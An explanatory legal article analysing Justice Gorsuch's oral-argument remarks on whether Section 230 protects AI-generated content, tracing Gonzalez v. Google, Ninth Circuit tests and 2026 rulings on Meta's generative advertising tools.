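# Justice Neil Gorsuch on whether Section 230 shields AI-generated content

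## Neil Gorsuch, Section 230 and the case against Google

Neil Gorsuch is an Associate Justice of the United States Supreme Court. On February 21, 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's video recommendations, he raised the possibility in an exchange with a lawyer that Section 230 does not cover text composed by artificial intelligence. Section 230 is the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post on them.

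Gorsuch sat on the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver, from August 2006 until April 2017 (Federal Judicial Center, *Gorsuch, Neil M*), when he took Antonin Scalia's former seat on the Supreme Court. As a textualist, he reads a statute by the ordinary meaning its words had when Congress adopted them, and gives little weight to what legislators expected or what would be convenient. In a 2020 opinion on workplace discrimination, he wrote, "Only the written word is the law" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Why Gorsuch upheld civil rights for LGBTQ Americans*).

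His opinion in the Supreme Court's *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021) illustrates the method. Some immigrants facing removal can ask to stay if they have spent ten years in the country, but the clock stops when the government serves "a notice to appear." The government sent Agusto Niz-Chavez a document with the charges, then another two months later with the time and place of his hearing. Writing for six justices, Gorsuch held that this did not stop the clock because "a" notice means one document, though he conceded that "a lot here turns on a small word." He reasoned that someone who buys "a car" does not expect to get the chassis today and the wheels next week.

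### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 grew out of an old problem in defamation law. *Section 230* (Dickinson, 2025) explains that the common law treated each repetition of a defamatory statement as a new wrong, so anyone who republished it was as liable as the first speaker. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's message, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. The ruling made it seem legally safer for a service not to moderate at all than to try. Congress passed Section 230 the next year.

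The central provision is subsection (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." The word "another" limits this protection to information that someone else provided. Suppose a diner falsely claims on a review site that a restaurant's owner poisoned a customer. The owner can sue the diner, but Section 230 blocks a defamation suit against the site for carrying the review. Section 230 would not protect the site if its own staff made the same false accusation in an article, because the words would be its own.

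Three definitions in subsection (f) fill in the terms:

- An interactive computer service, under (f)(2), is "any information service, system, or access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Websites, platforms and search engines all qualify.
- An information content provider, under (f)(3), is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people through the internet or another such service.
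- An access software provider, under (f)(4), is a provider of software or tools that do any of a list of things to content. The list includes to "filter, screen, allow, or disallow" it, to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, and to search, organize, reorganize or translate it.

Some lawyers thought the last definition would decide *Gonzalez*. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, called the argument from (f)(4) "key to the case" and credited Daphne Keller of Stanford with drawing attention to it. The argument is that Congress listed picking and choosing among the things a protected service does, so a service that picks videos for its users is doing what Congress had in mind. A group of internet law scholars made this argument to the Court in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* (a filing by someone who is not a party to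 the case), writing that automated recommendations "perform exactly those functions."

That argument has a limit that matters for AI. Meeting definition (f)(4) makes a company an interactive computer service, but some of the information on its site may still be its own. A company can be protected for a user's post and unprotected for its own article on the same page, and under (f)(3) it is a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. Congress did not define "creation" or "development," and it gave no rule for when a service that digests other people's material has begun to develop its own.

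### Two tests from the Ninth Circuit

Judges had to supply that rule. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, did much of the work. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the three-judge panel that heard the family's appeal reviewed the precedents at length (Christen, Berzon and Gould, 2021).

The material contribution test comes from a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site that matched people seeking rooms with people offering them. Before users could search or post, the site made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and describe the housemate they wanted by the same criteria, choosing from answers the site had written. The plaintiffs said this violated housing discrimination laws. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop the discriminatory answers and so had no protection for them. The site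 kept its protection for an open "Additional Comments" box, where users wrote whatever they liked. Under this test, a service that adds to content keeps its protection unless it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Several other federal appeals courts have since adopted the same test.

The same decision, in 2008, introduced the idea of "neutral tools" into the law to explain why the Ninth Circuit had ruled for a dating site in 2003. A prankster had posted a fake and libelous profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on the site. The site sorted and matched profiles, which helped the libel spread, but it had not asked for libel, and its policies forbade it. In 2019 the court applied the idea to algorithms, in a suit by the mother of Wesley Greer, who died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he had met through a message board. The board's software had analyzed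 users' posts and recommended groups to them. The court held that such recommendations and notifications were tools for passing on what others wrote and "not content in and of themselves."

"Neutral" has two meanings in these cases. The dating site was neutral because it did not encourage unlawful posts. By the time of *Gonzalez*, the emphasis had shifted to whether an algorithm treats all third-party content alike. An algorithm could meet that test by applying one formula to everything and still, by its design, reward the worst material. The statute contains neither "neutral tools" nor "material contribution", and Gorsuch would press the absence of "neutral tools" at the argument.

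### The Gonzalez family's lawsuit

Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, was studying in Paris in the fall of 2015. On November 13 three gunmen from the terrorist group ISIS fired into the café where she was eating with friends and killed her. The shooting was one of several attacks in the city that day, and ISIS claimed responsibility the next day in a written statement and a YouTube video.

Her father sued Google, which owns YouTube, along with Twitter and Facebook, in June 2016. Other relatives joined him, and they later narrowed the case to Google. They relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets US nationals injured by international terrorism recover triple damages. A 2016 amendment extended the act to those who aid and abet an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance." The family alleged that YouTube's algorithms had helped ISIS recruit by using each viewer's history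 to recommend its videos to the people most likely to want them. They did not claim that Google had made any of the videos. They alleged that two of the twelve attackers had posted links to ISIS recruitment videos on YouTube, and that one of the gunmen at the café had appeared in such a video in 2014. They also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS.

The trial court dismissed the case, and in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one. Nobody disputed that Google ran an interactive computer service. The family argued that they were not treating Google as a publisher, only holding it to a duty not to support terrorists, the same duty that would stop Walmart from supplying ISIS with fertilizer. The majority answered that the support they complained of was publication itself. The family also argued that Google had created content of its own, which they called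 "mosaics", by pairing ISIS videos with chosen advertisements and other videos. The majority rejected this argument based on precedent, because YouTube's algorithms, by the family's own account, did not treat ISIS videos differently from any others, and Google's policies prohibited ISIS videos. It compared the system to a search engine, saying that it was more sophisticated but still selected third-party content in response to what a user puts in.

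The judges held that Section 230 did not bar the claim about advertising money, because paying someone is not publishing what he posts. But the claim failed under the Anti-Terrorism Act. Direct liability requires an act that appears intended to intimidate or coerce, and the family had alleged only that Google wanted to make money. Their aiding-and-abetting claim, based on the same facts, also failed.

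Christen and colleagues, in the majority, wrote that they shared the dissent's concerns about the breadth of Section 230 but were "not writing on a blank slate." Marsha Berzon, who joined the majority opinion in full, wrote separately to urge the whole Ninth Circuit to reconsider whether the law covers recommendations made by machine learning. Ronald Gould dissented and would have let the claims about the algorithms go forward. The full court declined to rehear the case in January 2022, and Gould (2022) dissented from that decision too.

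### The road to the Supreme Court

In its petition to the Supreme Court, *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, the family asked whether (c)(1) protects a service when it makes "targeted recommendations" of other people's information, or only when it performs "traditional editorial functions," such as deciding whether to display or withdraw an item. The family cited three appeals judges who had rejected protection for such recommendations. The justices agreed in October 2022 to hear the case. As Dickinson points out, they had never issued a decision interpreting Section 230, although lower courts had spent a quarter of a century extending it from defamation to nearly every kind of claim. Dickinson calls the choices those courts made in extending it "textually defensible, but questionable." The lack of Supreme Court precedent on the meaning of such a widely used statute gave a judge with Gorsuch's method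 an unusual opening.

The Court also took *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which arose from the murder of Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian citizen, in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub on January 1, 2017. His family had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting. The trial court dismissed the suit without reaching Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in the same opinion that ruled against the Gonzalez family. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* (2022) describes Twitter's petition as conditional, and the justices granted it after granting *Gonzalez*. The Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2022), the official statement of the issues, frames the question as whether a company that offers "generic, widely available services" to everyone and regularly works to keep terrorists off them had knowingly given substantial assistance to an attack.

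Howe (2023) noted in *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet* that Section 230 was not before the justices in that second case. The two cases were still closely tied. If running a platform that terrorists also used did not amount to aiding and abetting, the Gonzalez family might have no claim for Section 230 to block, and the Court could leave the statute alone. It scheduled the arguments for consecutive days, with *Gonzalez* first. According to the official transcript, the Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), Eric Schnapper argued for the family, Lisa Blatt for Google, and Malcolm Stewart, a Deputy Solicitor General, for the federal government. The government was not a party but wanted the Ninth Circuit's judgment set aside.

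Generative AI became widely known between the Court's grant of review in *Gonzalez* and the argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes essays, verse and answers to questions on request, on November 30, 2022, eight weeks after the Court took the case. On February 6, 2023, Google, the defendant, announced a rival called Bard, which would answer the public's questions in sentences composed by Google's own software. A day later, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that replied in written paragraphs. Bard's first public demonstration included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the error made headlines less than two weeks before the argument.

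The lawsuit did not involve AI-generated content. People had filmed and uploaded the ISIS videos, and the Ninth Circuit had compared YouTube to a traditional search engine, which points to pages that others have written. However, the 2021 majority left some room for other cases. In response to Gould's dissent, it said it had not held that "machine-learning algorithms can never produce content within the meaning of Section 230."

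## What Gorsuch said about AI at the oral argument

The argument in *Gonzalez* lasted two hours and forty-one minutes. After open questioning of each lawyer, Chief Justice John Roberts called on the other justices one at a time, and Gorsuch used all three of his turns to try out the same reading of the statute. The phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs six times in the official transcript, *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*. Gorsuch used it three times with Eric Schnapper, the Gonzalez family's lawyer, and once with Malcolm Stewart, the government's lawyer. Justice Clarence Thomas and Stewart each used it once. Nobody used it while Lisa Blatt, Google's lawyer, was arguing.

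### The exchange with Schnapper

Before Gorsuch's first turn, the justices had been asking about neutral algorithms. Thomas asked whether YouTube used the same algorithm for ISIS videos as for cooking videos. Schnapper said it did, but that a neutral algorithm "doesn't alter the application of the statute." Justice Elena Kagan called Section 230 a "pre-algorithm statute" that judges now had to apply in a "post-algorithm world," a phrase Gorsuch later borrowed.

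Gorsuch started from (f)(4), which defines an access software provider and lists functions such as picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting content. He said judges might regard those activities as providing content in a First Amendment case, but Congress seemed to treat them as something different in this statute, and to protect them. He asked whether Schnapper agreed. Schnapper said no and tried to explain, but Gorsuch told him to assume the point for the moment, and also to assume that a company has "got to do something beyond that" to become a content provider under (f)(3).

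Gorsuch raised AI while restating Schnapper's argument. As he understood it, the Ninth Circuit's neutral tools rule is wrong because "artificial intelligence can generate some forms of content" even when it follows neutral rules. "I mean, artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he said. That would be content "that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting," he said, "and that is not protected." He then said, "let's assume that's right."

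Gorsuch begins the remark by summarizing Schnapper's position and ends it with an assumption made for the sake of a further question. Only the sentence about poetry and polemics, which describes what software can do, is plainly his own. The words "that is not protected" could be the end of his summary or his own conclusion, and the transcript does not make clear which.

The summary was about half right. *Brief for Petitioners* (Schnapper, Tolchin and Altman, 2023) had a section arguing that "neutrally-created information" is still information under (c)(1), so a company that provides it has no defense. But Schnapper had not brought up AI at the argument, and the example of a machine that writes poems was Gorsuch's. Schnapper had talked mostly about thumbnails, the small pictures that YouTube displays to get people to click on a video. He said YouTube partly creates them because it adds a web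 address to each one.

Gorsuch used the assumption to ask what the Court should do about YouTube's recommendations, and he saw three options. The Court could say that YouTube generates its own content when it tells a viewer what is "up next." It could say that the recommendation is "more like picking and choosing." Or it could hold that the neutral tools test was mistaken, because algorithms can sometimes generate content through artificial intelligence, and send the case back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider.

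Roberts later came close to the first of these when he told Blatt that a recommendation is information provided only by YouTube or Google. Blatt argued that recommending is a kind of organizing and that all publishing requires organizing. The remand would have let the Court correct the legal test without choosing between them. But it depended on Gorsuch's complaint that the Ninth Circuit "wasn't sensitive to that possibility," which was not quite fair, since the 2021 majority had expressly declined to hold that machine-learning algorithms can never produce content.

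Gorsuch asked, "What's wrong with that?" Schnapper answered that it was not his side's theory, but that he would take it if the alternative was Blatt's. Gorsuch said he was asking whether this was "a correct analysis of the statutory terms," not whether Schnapper would take a win any way he could get it. Schnapper then said yes, several times. He said an algorithm could create a catalogue of ISIS videos, and that the catalogue would not be third-party content. He compared it to an editor's compilation, which copyright law treats as a separate work even if nobody could copyright the pieces.

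This was a much bolder claim than the one about poetry. Someone who makes a compilation contributes the selection and arrangement, which are close to the activities Gorsuch had just asked Schnapper to treat as protected. Unlike a poem, a catalogue of other people's videos may contain nothing new except their order. If Schnapper's example were sound, very little would remain of the protection for picking and choosing. Gorsuch thanked him and stopped there, without saying whether he accepted the example.

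### Thomas's question and the exchange with Stewart

Thomas was the first to return to the subject. Early in Stewart's argument, he asked for a response to "Justice Gorsuch's hypothetical," which he described as one about AI "creating content organizational decisions." This description changed Gorsuch's hypothetical from software that writes content to software that arranges it.

Stewart said that if artificial intelligence chose which video went into a viewer's queue, the choice would still be "the platform's own choice," because the people who post videos on YouTube do not direct them to particular viewers. Section 230 would therefore not bar the family from suing over it, though they would still need a law that the choice had violated. He applied the same reasoning to how search engines handle misspellings. Google finds a famous person even if the user gets the name slightly wrong, while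 the Supreme Court's docket search had found nothing when he left the last letter off "Google." Whoever runs the search engine decides which way it will work. On this view, the choice belongs to the platform whether a person or a program makes it, but Stewart did not say what would follow if the program composed the material itself.

Later, in his own turn with Stewart, Gorsuch again presented the reasoning as the lawyer's ("your argument is," "your argument, I think, goes") and asked at the end whether he had given "a fair summary." This was the fullest of his three versions. He said a service may order, pick, choose, analyze and digest content "however they wish," and Section 230 protects it "whether using a neutral tool or not." But the service has no protection for content generated "beyond those functions," and neutrality is irrelevant there too. He again used artificial intelligence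 as his example of content generated by neutral rules.

Neutrality therefore doesn't determine whether Section 230 applies. A search engine that ranks other people's pages with an obvious slant is still protected, because ranking is on the list, but a program that writes a defamatory paragraph is not, even if it follows evenhanded rules. Gorsuch proposed that the Ninth Circuit replace the neutral tools test with what he called "the content test," and again suggested a remand.

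### The exchange with Blatt

With Blatt, Gorsuch stopped summarizing the lawyer's argument and said how the issue seemed to him. He said that if picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting are protected, then "providing content must be something more than that," and asked whether that was right. Blatt told him he was "absolutely correct" and added that a service cannot create or partly develop information just by sorting it.

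Gorsuch then asked Blatt to agree that there must be some "residual content" for which an interactive computer service can be liable. She began, "Not on this complaint." Gorsuch said he meant only in the abstract, and she agreed.

Blatt did not say what belonged in that residue, but two other answers she gave that morning offer examples. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Justice Samuel Alito asked whether a YouTube label identifying certain videos as coming from responsible news providers would be Google's own content, and she said yes. She had also told Thomas that a website could endorse a video so strongly that it adopted the content as its own. In both cases, a company adds its own words to someone else's material. Gorsuch did not mention AI in this exchange, so Google's lawyer never had to say whether Section 230 would protect an answer composed by Bard, which the company had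 announced fifteen days earlier.

Gorsuch went on to list three objections to the neutral tools test:

- Its language "isn't anywhere in the statute."
- People can use "algorithms as well as persons to generate content," so the presence of an algorithm does not show that the content came from someone else.
- He was "not even sure any algorithm really is neutral," because companies design most of them to maximize profits. He had told Stewart that some also promote a company's own products or prefer one point of view.

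Gorsuch's objection that algorithms can generate content repeats the point of his poetry remark, but without the poetry example and without attributing the point to anyone else. It is probably the best evidence in the transcript of his own view, though he qualified it with "it seems to me."

Gorsuch's doubt about whether any algorithm is neutral is less damaging to the Ninth Circuit. Blatt replied that "neutral" here meant neutral with respect to content. YouTube could design its algorithm entirely for profit and still apply the same formula to ISIS videos and recipes. In his rebuttal, though, Schnapper described an algorithm that notices that many graduates of Spelman and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, live in Prince George's County, Maryland. It might then show that county to Black people looking for a home near Washington, and neighboring Montgomery County to white people,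 even though nobody had programmed it to sort by race. Schnapper thought calling the algorithm "neutral" meant little once the company knew what was happening.

Few people at the argument wanted to keep the neutral tools test. Stewart said that neutrality was not part of the (c)(1) analysis, though it mattered a great deal in deciding whether a company had aided terrorists. Free Speech For People (2022), an advocacy group, had also argued in an amicus brief that neutrality was irrelevant to whether a service had created or developed content. Even Blatt had told Kagan that Section 230 would protect an algorithm designed to push ISIS videos, unless the company had actually colluded with ISIS. When Gorsuch suggested that she was not defending the neutral tools principle either, she said that she was, as an answer to Kagan's worry about biased algorithms, though on her account Google would have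 won without it.

She did resist the remand. Earlier she had told Kagan that she agreed with Gorsuch, except for his suggestion that the Ninth Circuit was at fault. Now she told him that the judges had used the phrase "neutral tools" only once or twice, "almost making fun of the complaint," and that it was not their test. Gorsuch replied that they read the opinion differently, and asked whether a remand would be right if his reading was correct. She still said no, because the family had alleged nothing wrongful about YouTube's algorithm apart from the way it organized videos.

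Gorsuch was right, up to a point, about what the Ninth Circuit had done. Fletcher, Granston and colleagues note in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur* that the majority had emphasized that no favoritism toward ISIS videos was alleged, so equal treatment was one of its reasons. But Gorsuch had also told Stewart that the Ninth Circuit protected "any information" a company provides using neutral tools, which is broader than what the majority held. Blatt's practical point is harder to answer. The family had not claimed that YouTube's software wrote anything, so a test that took AI-generated content into account might well have led to the same result.

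### The argument step by step

Taken together, the three exchanges contain an argument with two premises about the statute, one about technology, and a conclusion:

1. A service that picks, chooses, analyzes or digests content, or does anything else listed in (f)(4), does not become a content provider by doing so, and Section 230 protects it.
2. To become a content provider, a service must do something more.
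3. AI can do something more, for example when it writes a poem or a polemic, and it makes no difference whether it follows neutral rules.
4. Section 230 therefore does not protect a service for that output.

Nearly all the disagreement was about the role of (f)(4). Schnapper explained his objection when Justice Brett Kavanaugh took over the questioning from Gorsuch. He pointed out that (f)(2) names three kinds of interactive computer service: an information service, a system, and an access software provider. The list in (f)(4) defines only the last of these, and he said YouTube is one of the other two. When Congress defined access software providers, he said, it was thinking of companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy, which in 1996 sent their customers diskettes with the software they needed to get online.

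That is a serious textual argument, but the wording of the definition also gives the other side some support. In the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), "software" includes "client or server software," and the definition also covers "enabling tools." Diskettes for home computers are client software, so Congress evidently meant to cover more than diskettes. An amicus brief from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued that Google both provides and uses such software and so falls "squarely within the class protected." Schnapper could reply that running software on one's own servers is different from providing it to somebody. Gorsuch had promised to get to this dispute "in a minute," but he never did.

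Kavanaugh was concerned about the structure of the statute. He told Schnapper that if organizing content is part of what makes a website an interactive computer service, it would be strange for the website to lose its protection by organizing content. Judges, he said, do not usually read a statute "to, in essence, defeat itself." He repeated the point to Stewart, whose position he thought would make the definition "a self-defeating provision." Stewart agreed that all search engines decide how to order content. But he did not think his position would leave Section 230 without effect, because very few laws regulate how websites order content, so people would seldom have grounds to sue over it.

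This is a strong reason to accept Gorsuch's starting point about picking and choosing, but it doesn't apply to AI-generated text, because composing a poem is not among the functions Congress used to define a protected service. A court could hold a company responsible for poems its software wrote without making the definition self-defeating.

Stewart accepted that a service doing the things on the list is entitled to the protection of (c)(1), but he rejected the idea in Gorsuch's summary that it is therefore immune for doing them. In his view, (c)(1) protects a company only from liability for third-party content. He gave the example of a job site that steers better-paid openings to white applicants and worse-paid ones to Black applicants with the same qualifications. The site wrote none of the listings and only matched them to users, which sounds very much like picking and choosing, but Stewart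 thought Section 230 should not block a discrimination suit.

In *Justices Confused by Plaintiff's Argument in Section 230 Case*, Digital Liberty, an advocacy group pleased with how the argument had gone, treated Gorsuch's use of (f)(4) as a good sign for the platforms. It reported that he appeared to accept a reading proposed in a brief by the Cato Institute, Americans for Tax Reform and the R Street Institute. That assessment seems right for recommendations. But Gorsuch also used the list in (f)(4) to mark where protection ends, and a company whose software writes its own material is worse off under his reading than under a rule that protects whatever neutral tools produce.

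The conclusion about AI holds whoever was right about (f)(4). If Schnapper was right, the list does not help YouTube, and a poem written by its software is still not information provided by someone else. The conclusion also holds on Stewart's view, because (c)(1) covers only third-party content. Blatt accepted the distinction as Gorsuch drew it.

Losing Section 230's protection is also different from losing a lawsuit. Gorsuch blurred this slightly when he told Stewart that content generated beyond the listed functions "is actionable." Section 230 would no longer stop the case, but the plaintiff would still have to prove defamation or some other wrong.

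The weakest part of Gorsuch's argument is the phrase "something beyond." He quoted only the second of the three items listed in (f)(4). The third includes translating, which goes further than picking or choosing because it produces words the user never wrote. On Gorsuch's account, a service must therefore go beyond the whole list to be a content provider, but that alone is not enough. Sharing advertising revenue with ISIS, as the family said Google had done, is not in (f)(4), but a company does not create a video by paying the person who made it. The service's role must also count as "creation or development" under (f)(3). Gorsuch did not quote those words in any of the three exchanges. Blatt came closest when she spoke of information "being created or developed." A poem that software composes on request easily fits the ordinary meaning of "creation," and Gorsuch did not apply his argument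 to a harder example.

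## The legal weight of the remark and what courts have held since

Gorsuch's remark about AI has no legal force because it was part of a question at oral argument. Courts make law through written decisions, and only a decision's holding binds later courts. The holding is the answer to a legal question that the judges had to settle to decide the case. In *Niz-Chavez*, the holding was that "a notice" means one document. Judges also write things that the result does not depend on, called dicta, which later courts can follow or not. A question at oral argument carries less weight than either. The justices have not yet voted, the one asking speaks for nobody else, and he may be pressing a view he doubts to find out how a lawyer will defend it.

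Gorsuch himself has been strict about separating a court's holding from its other statements. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state regulation of social media, he joined a separate opinion by Justice Alito that called the holding narrow and everything else in the majority opinion "nonbinding dicta." By that reasoning, a remark from the bench certainly isn't binding.

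The remark also rested on an assumption, which Gorsuch stated explicitly. Even a published decision is not precedent for "matters that are simply assumed," a rule the Ninth Circuit repeated in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A lawyer can still borrow his reasoning, and a judge can find it persuasive, but only on its merits, like an argument from a law review.

### How the press reported it

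The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presented the remark as a conclusion that laws protecting online expression do not apply to ChatGPT and similar systems. The article then quoted him saying "Let's assume that's right," which does not fit its headline.

VentureBeat quoted the same sentences but wrote that Gorsuch had used generative AI "as a hypothetical example" of something Section 230 would not protect. It also cited the Washington Post's view that it was "an open question" whether companies could be sued over what their chatbots say. This was the better account, although software that writes poems already existed in February 2023, and Gorsuch was assuming only the legal consequence. Both outlets began their quotation at the sentence about poetry, leaving out the earlier words that showed he was restating Schnapper's argument.

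### How Gonzalez ended

The Court decided both terrorism cases on May 18, 2023. In *Taamneh*, the suit over the Istanbul nightclub attack, Thomas wrote for all nine justices that the family had not stated a claim for aiding and abetting. In a passage quoted by Reason, he wrote that a contrary ruling would "effectively hold any sort of communications provider liable for any sort of wrongdoing" just for knowing that wrongdoers used its services and failing to stop them. Thomas also thought it important that the companies' algorithms were indifferent to what they recommended. Neutrality therefore mattered in deciding whether a company had helped terrorists, which is where Stewart had said it belonged.

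The Court's opinion in *Gonzalez* was unsigned and three pages long. Covington's *The US Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) explains that the family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*. They also had not asked the justices to review the separate ruling on advertising revenue. The Court therefore said that what remained of the complaint appeared "to state little, if any, plausible claim for relief," and declined to apply Section 230 to it. Proskauer's *Antitrust and Section 230* notes that the justices set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.

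Gorsuch had also suggested a remand, but with an instruction to replace the neutral tools test, which the Court did not give. He wrote no separate opinion in either case, so we can't tell from them whether he still held the view he had tried out in February. The older Ninth Circuit decisions on neutral tools, including the one about Wesley Greer's death, remained in force.

### What Gorsuch has said and signed since

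A year after *Gonzalez*, Gorsuch returned to Section 230 with different questions at the Supreme Court argument in *NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton* (2024), which concerned a Texas law limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. Paul Clement, arguing for the platforms' trade association, said the First Amendment protected their editorial discretion to choose which posts to carry. According to the transcript, Gorsuch pointed out that algorithms "arrange, sort, promote" some posts over others. He asked whether that was the platforms' own speech and, if so, whether they would be liable for it.

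Clement said no, because Section 230 would be "self-defeating" if it withdrew protection from the editorial work that Congress wanted to encourage. Kavanaugh had made the same point in *Gonzalez*. Gorsuch was not satisfied: "So it seems like we have speech and then we have speech." Yet in *Gonzalez* he had suggested that picking and choosing might count as content under the First Amendment but not under Section 230, which is very close to Clement's answer. He may have changed his mind or been testing both lawyers. He called the issue "a really hard question for us," which suggests that he had not settled it.

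Gorsuch has since joined two written opinions that bear on the subject. The one about Section 230 came on July 2, 2024, when the Court declined to hear a suit against Snapchat. A teacher had groomed a 15-year-old boy, sending him explicit content on the app, where messages delete automatically. The boy sued over the app's design, and the lower courts held that Section 230 barred his claims. Thomas (2024), in *Doe v. Snap, Inc*, dissented from the refusal to hear the case, and Gorsuch joined him. Thomas wrote that lower courts had extended a statute with a "narrow focus" to shield platforms from liability for their own misconduct. He also objected that platforms claim users' content as their own speech when they want constitutional protection, but deny that it is theirs when they are sued.

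Reid, in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap*, traces that objection to Gorsuch's exchange with Clement and calls it confused. A platform's choice of posts is separate from the posts themselves, and (c)(1) only prevents courts from treating the platform as the speaker of the posts. Reid is right about moderation, because a company can claim its selection of a user's post as its own speech without being the post's author. But this reasoning assumes that a user wrote the post, so it helps a company less when its own software wrote the words.

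The Snapchat dissent is good evidence that Gorsuch wants the Court to take up Section 230 and suspects that lower courts have read it too broadly. It is weak evidence of his views on AI, because it does not mention AI and the teacher, not the company, wrote the messages in the case. Goldman's *Justice Thomas Hates on Section 230. Again* describes Thomas's writings of this kind as "non-precedential," and this dissent is no more binding because Gorsuch joined it.

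The other opinion was Alito's in *Moody*, which came out the day before and covered the Texas law and a similar one from Florida. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes the passage in which Alito noted that many large platforms were starting to moderate with AI, and that even its programmers do not really understand its decisions. He asked, "Are such decisions equally expressive as the decisions made by humans?" Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, raised a similar doubt about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts those are.

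These passages concern the First Amendment and software that removes or ranks what other people wrote. Neither justice was discussing who is responsible under Section 230 for text that software composes. Alito's doubts could still matter to an AI company, because a court could find it responsible for its chatbot's words under (f)(3) and also hesitate to treat those words as the company's protected speech, leaving it without either defense. But Alito only raised the issue, and ended with another question: "Should we at least think about this?"

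The Court has passed up several chances to interpret Section 230 since then. In 2025 it declined to review rulings in favor of the dating app Grindr and partly in favor of the messaging app Yolo. That October, according to TechFreedom's *Patterson v Meta 230 Brief* (2026), it also declined to hear *M.P. v. Meta*, in which the family of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalizing the killer. Mealey's reported in *High Court Distributes Petition For Conference In CDA Violations Suit Against X* (2026) that another petition, about child sexual abuse material on Twitter, went to the justices' private conference in the spring of 2026. In June, Calvert (2026) was still asking in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* whether a Supreme Court battle was coming.

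### Two rulings on Meta's advertising tools

On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, a trial judge in the Northern District of California, ruled in two proposed class actions against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The two cases differed from each other on almost exactly the point Gorsuch had raised. Both arose from "pump-and-dump" frauds, in which scammers used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to draw people into investment groups, persuaded them to buy an obscure Chinese stock, and sold their own shares once the price had risen.

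The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had lost money on such a stock. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes the advertisements, which appeared to show Kevin O'Leary of the television program *Shark Tank* and Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, promoting stock-tip groups. The investors alleged that Meta had helped to make the ads through three tools:

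- Flexible Format chooses an ad's images, layout and placement according to what Meta predicts will perform best.
- Dynamic Creative mixes and matches the images, video, text and audio an advertiser supplies, and produces different versions for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text.

Seeborg applied the material contribution test and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The alleged illegality was in the false statements, and the investors alleged that Meta's software wrote some of them. The evidence included an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10 percent weekly returns. The tool repeated the promise and added lines including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and an offer of steady weekly income from a "proven system."

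Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers. But he wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta," in a passage Goldman quotes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. This is the closest the ruling comes to Gorsuch's argument. Seeborg's reasoning also implies that a user's request does not make the new words the user's alone.

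Under Gorsuch's reading of the statute, Flexible Format and much of Dynamic Creative would probably keep their protection, because choosing an image and reorganizing what an advertiser uploaded are both on the list in (f)(4). Advantage+ Creative would probably lose it when it wrote a new promise. Seeborg cited an earlier ruling, *Forrest v. Meta*, as accepting that adjusting an ad's appearance to attract more attention could be enough to lose protection, and he treated the AI-generated text as further strengthening the investors' case. His reading protects platforms less than Gorsuch's, since it could remove protection for layout changes that help honest ads as much as fraudulent ones.

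The claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment survived. For the fraud claim, the investors had to show that Meta knew about the fraud. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this because the ads had passed Meta's review despite being "facially ridiculous." Meta objected that software, not people, had reviewed the ads, a response Seeborg called "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet objects that this reasoning penalizes a company for having automated review instead of none.

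The plaintiffs in the companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026), were financial professionals whom the scammers had impersonated. One fraud used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, along with quotations invented for him, to promote a company called Pheton Holdings. On July 29, 2025, Pheton lost about 90 percent of its market value in minutes.

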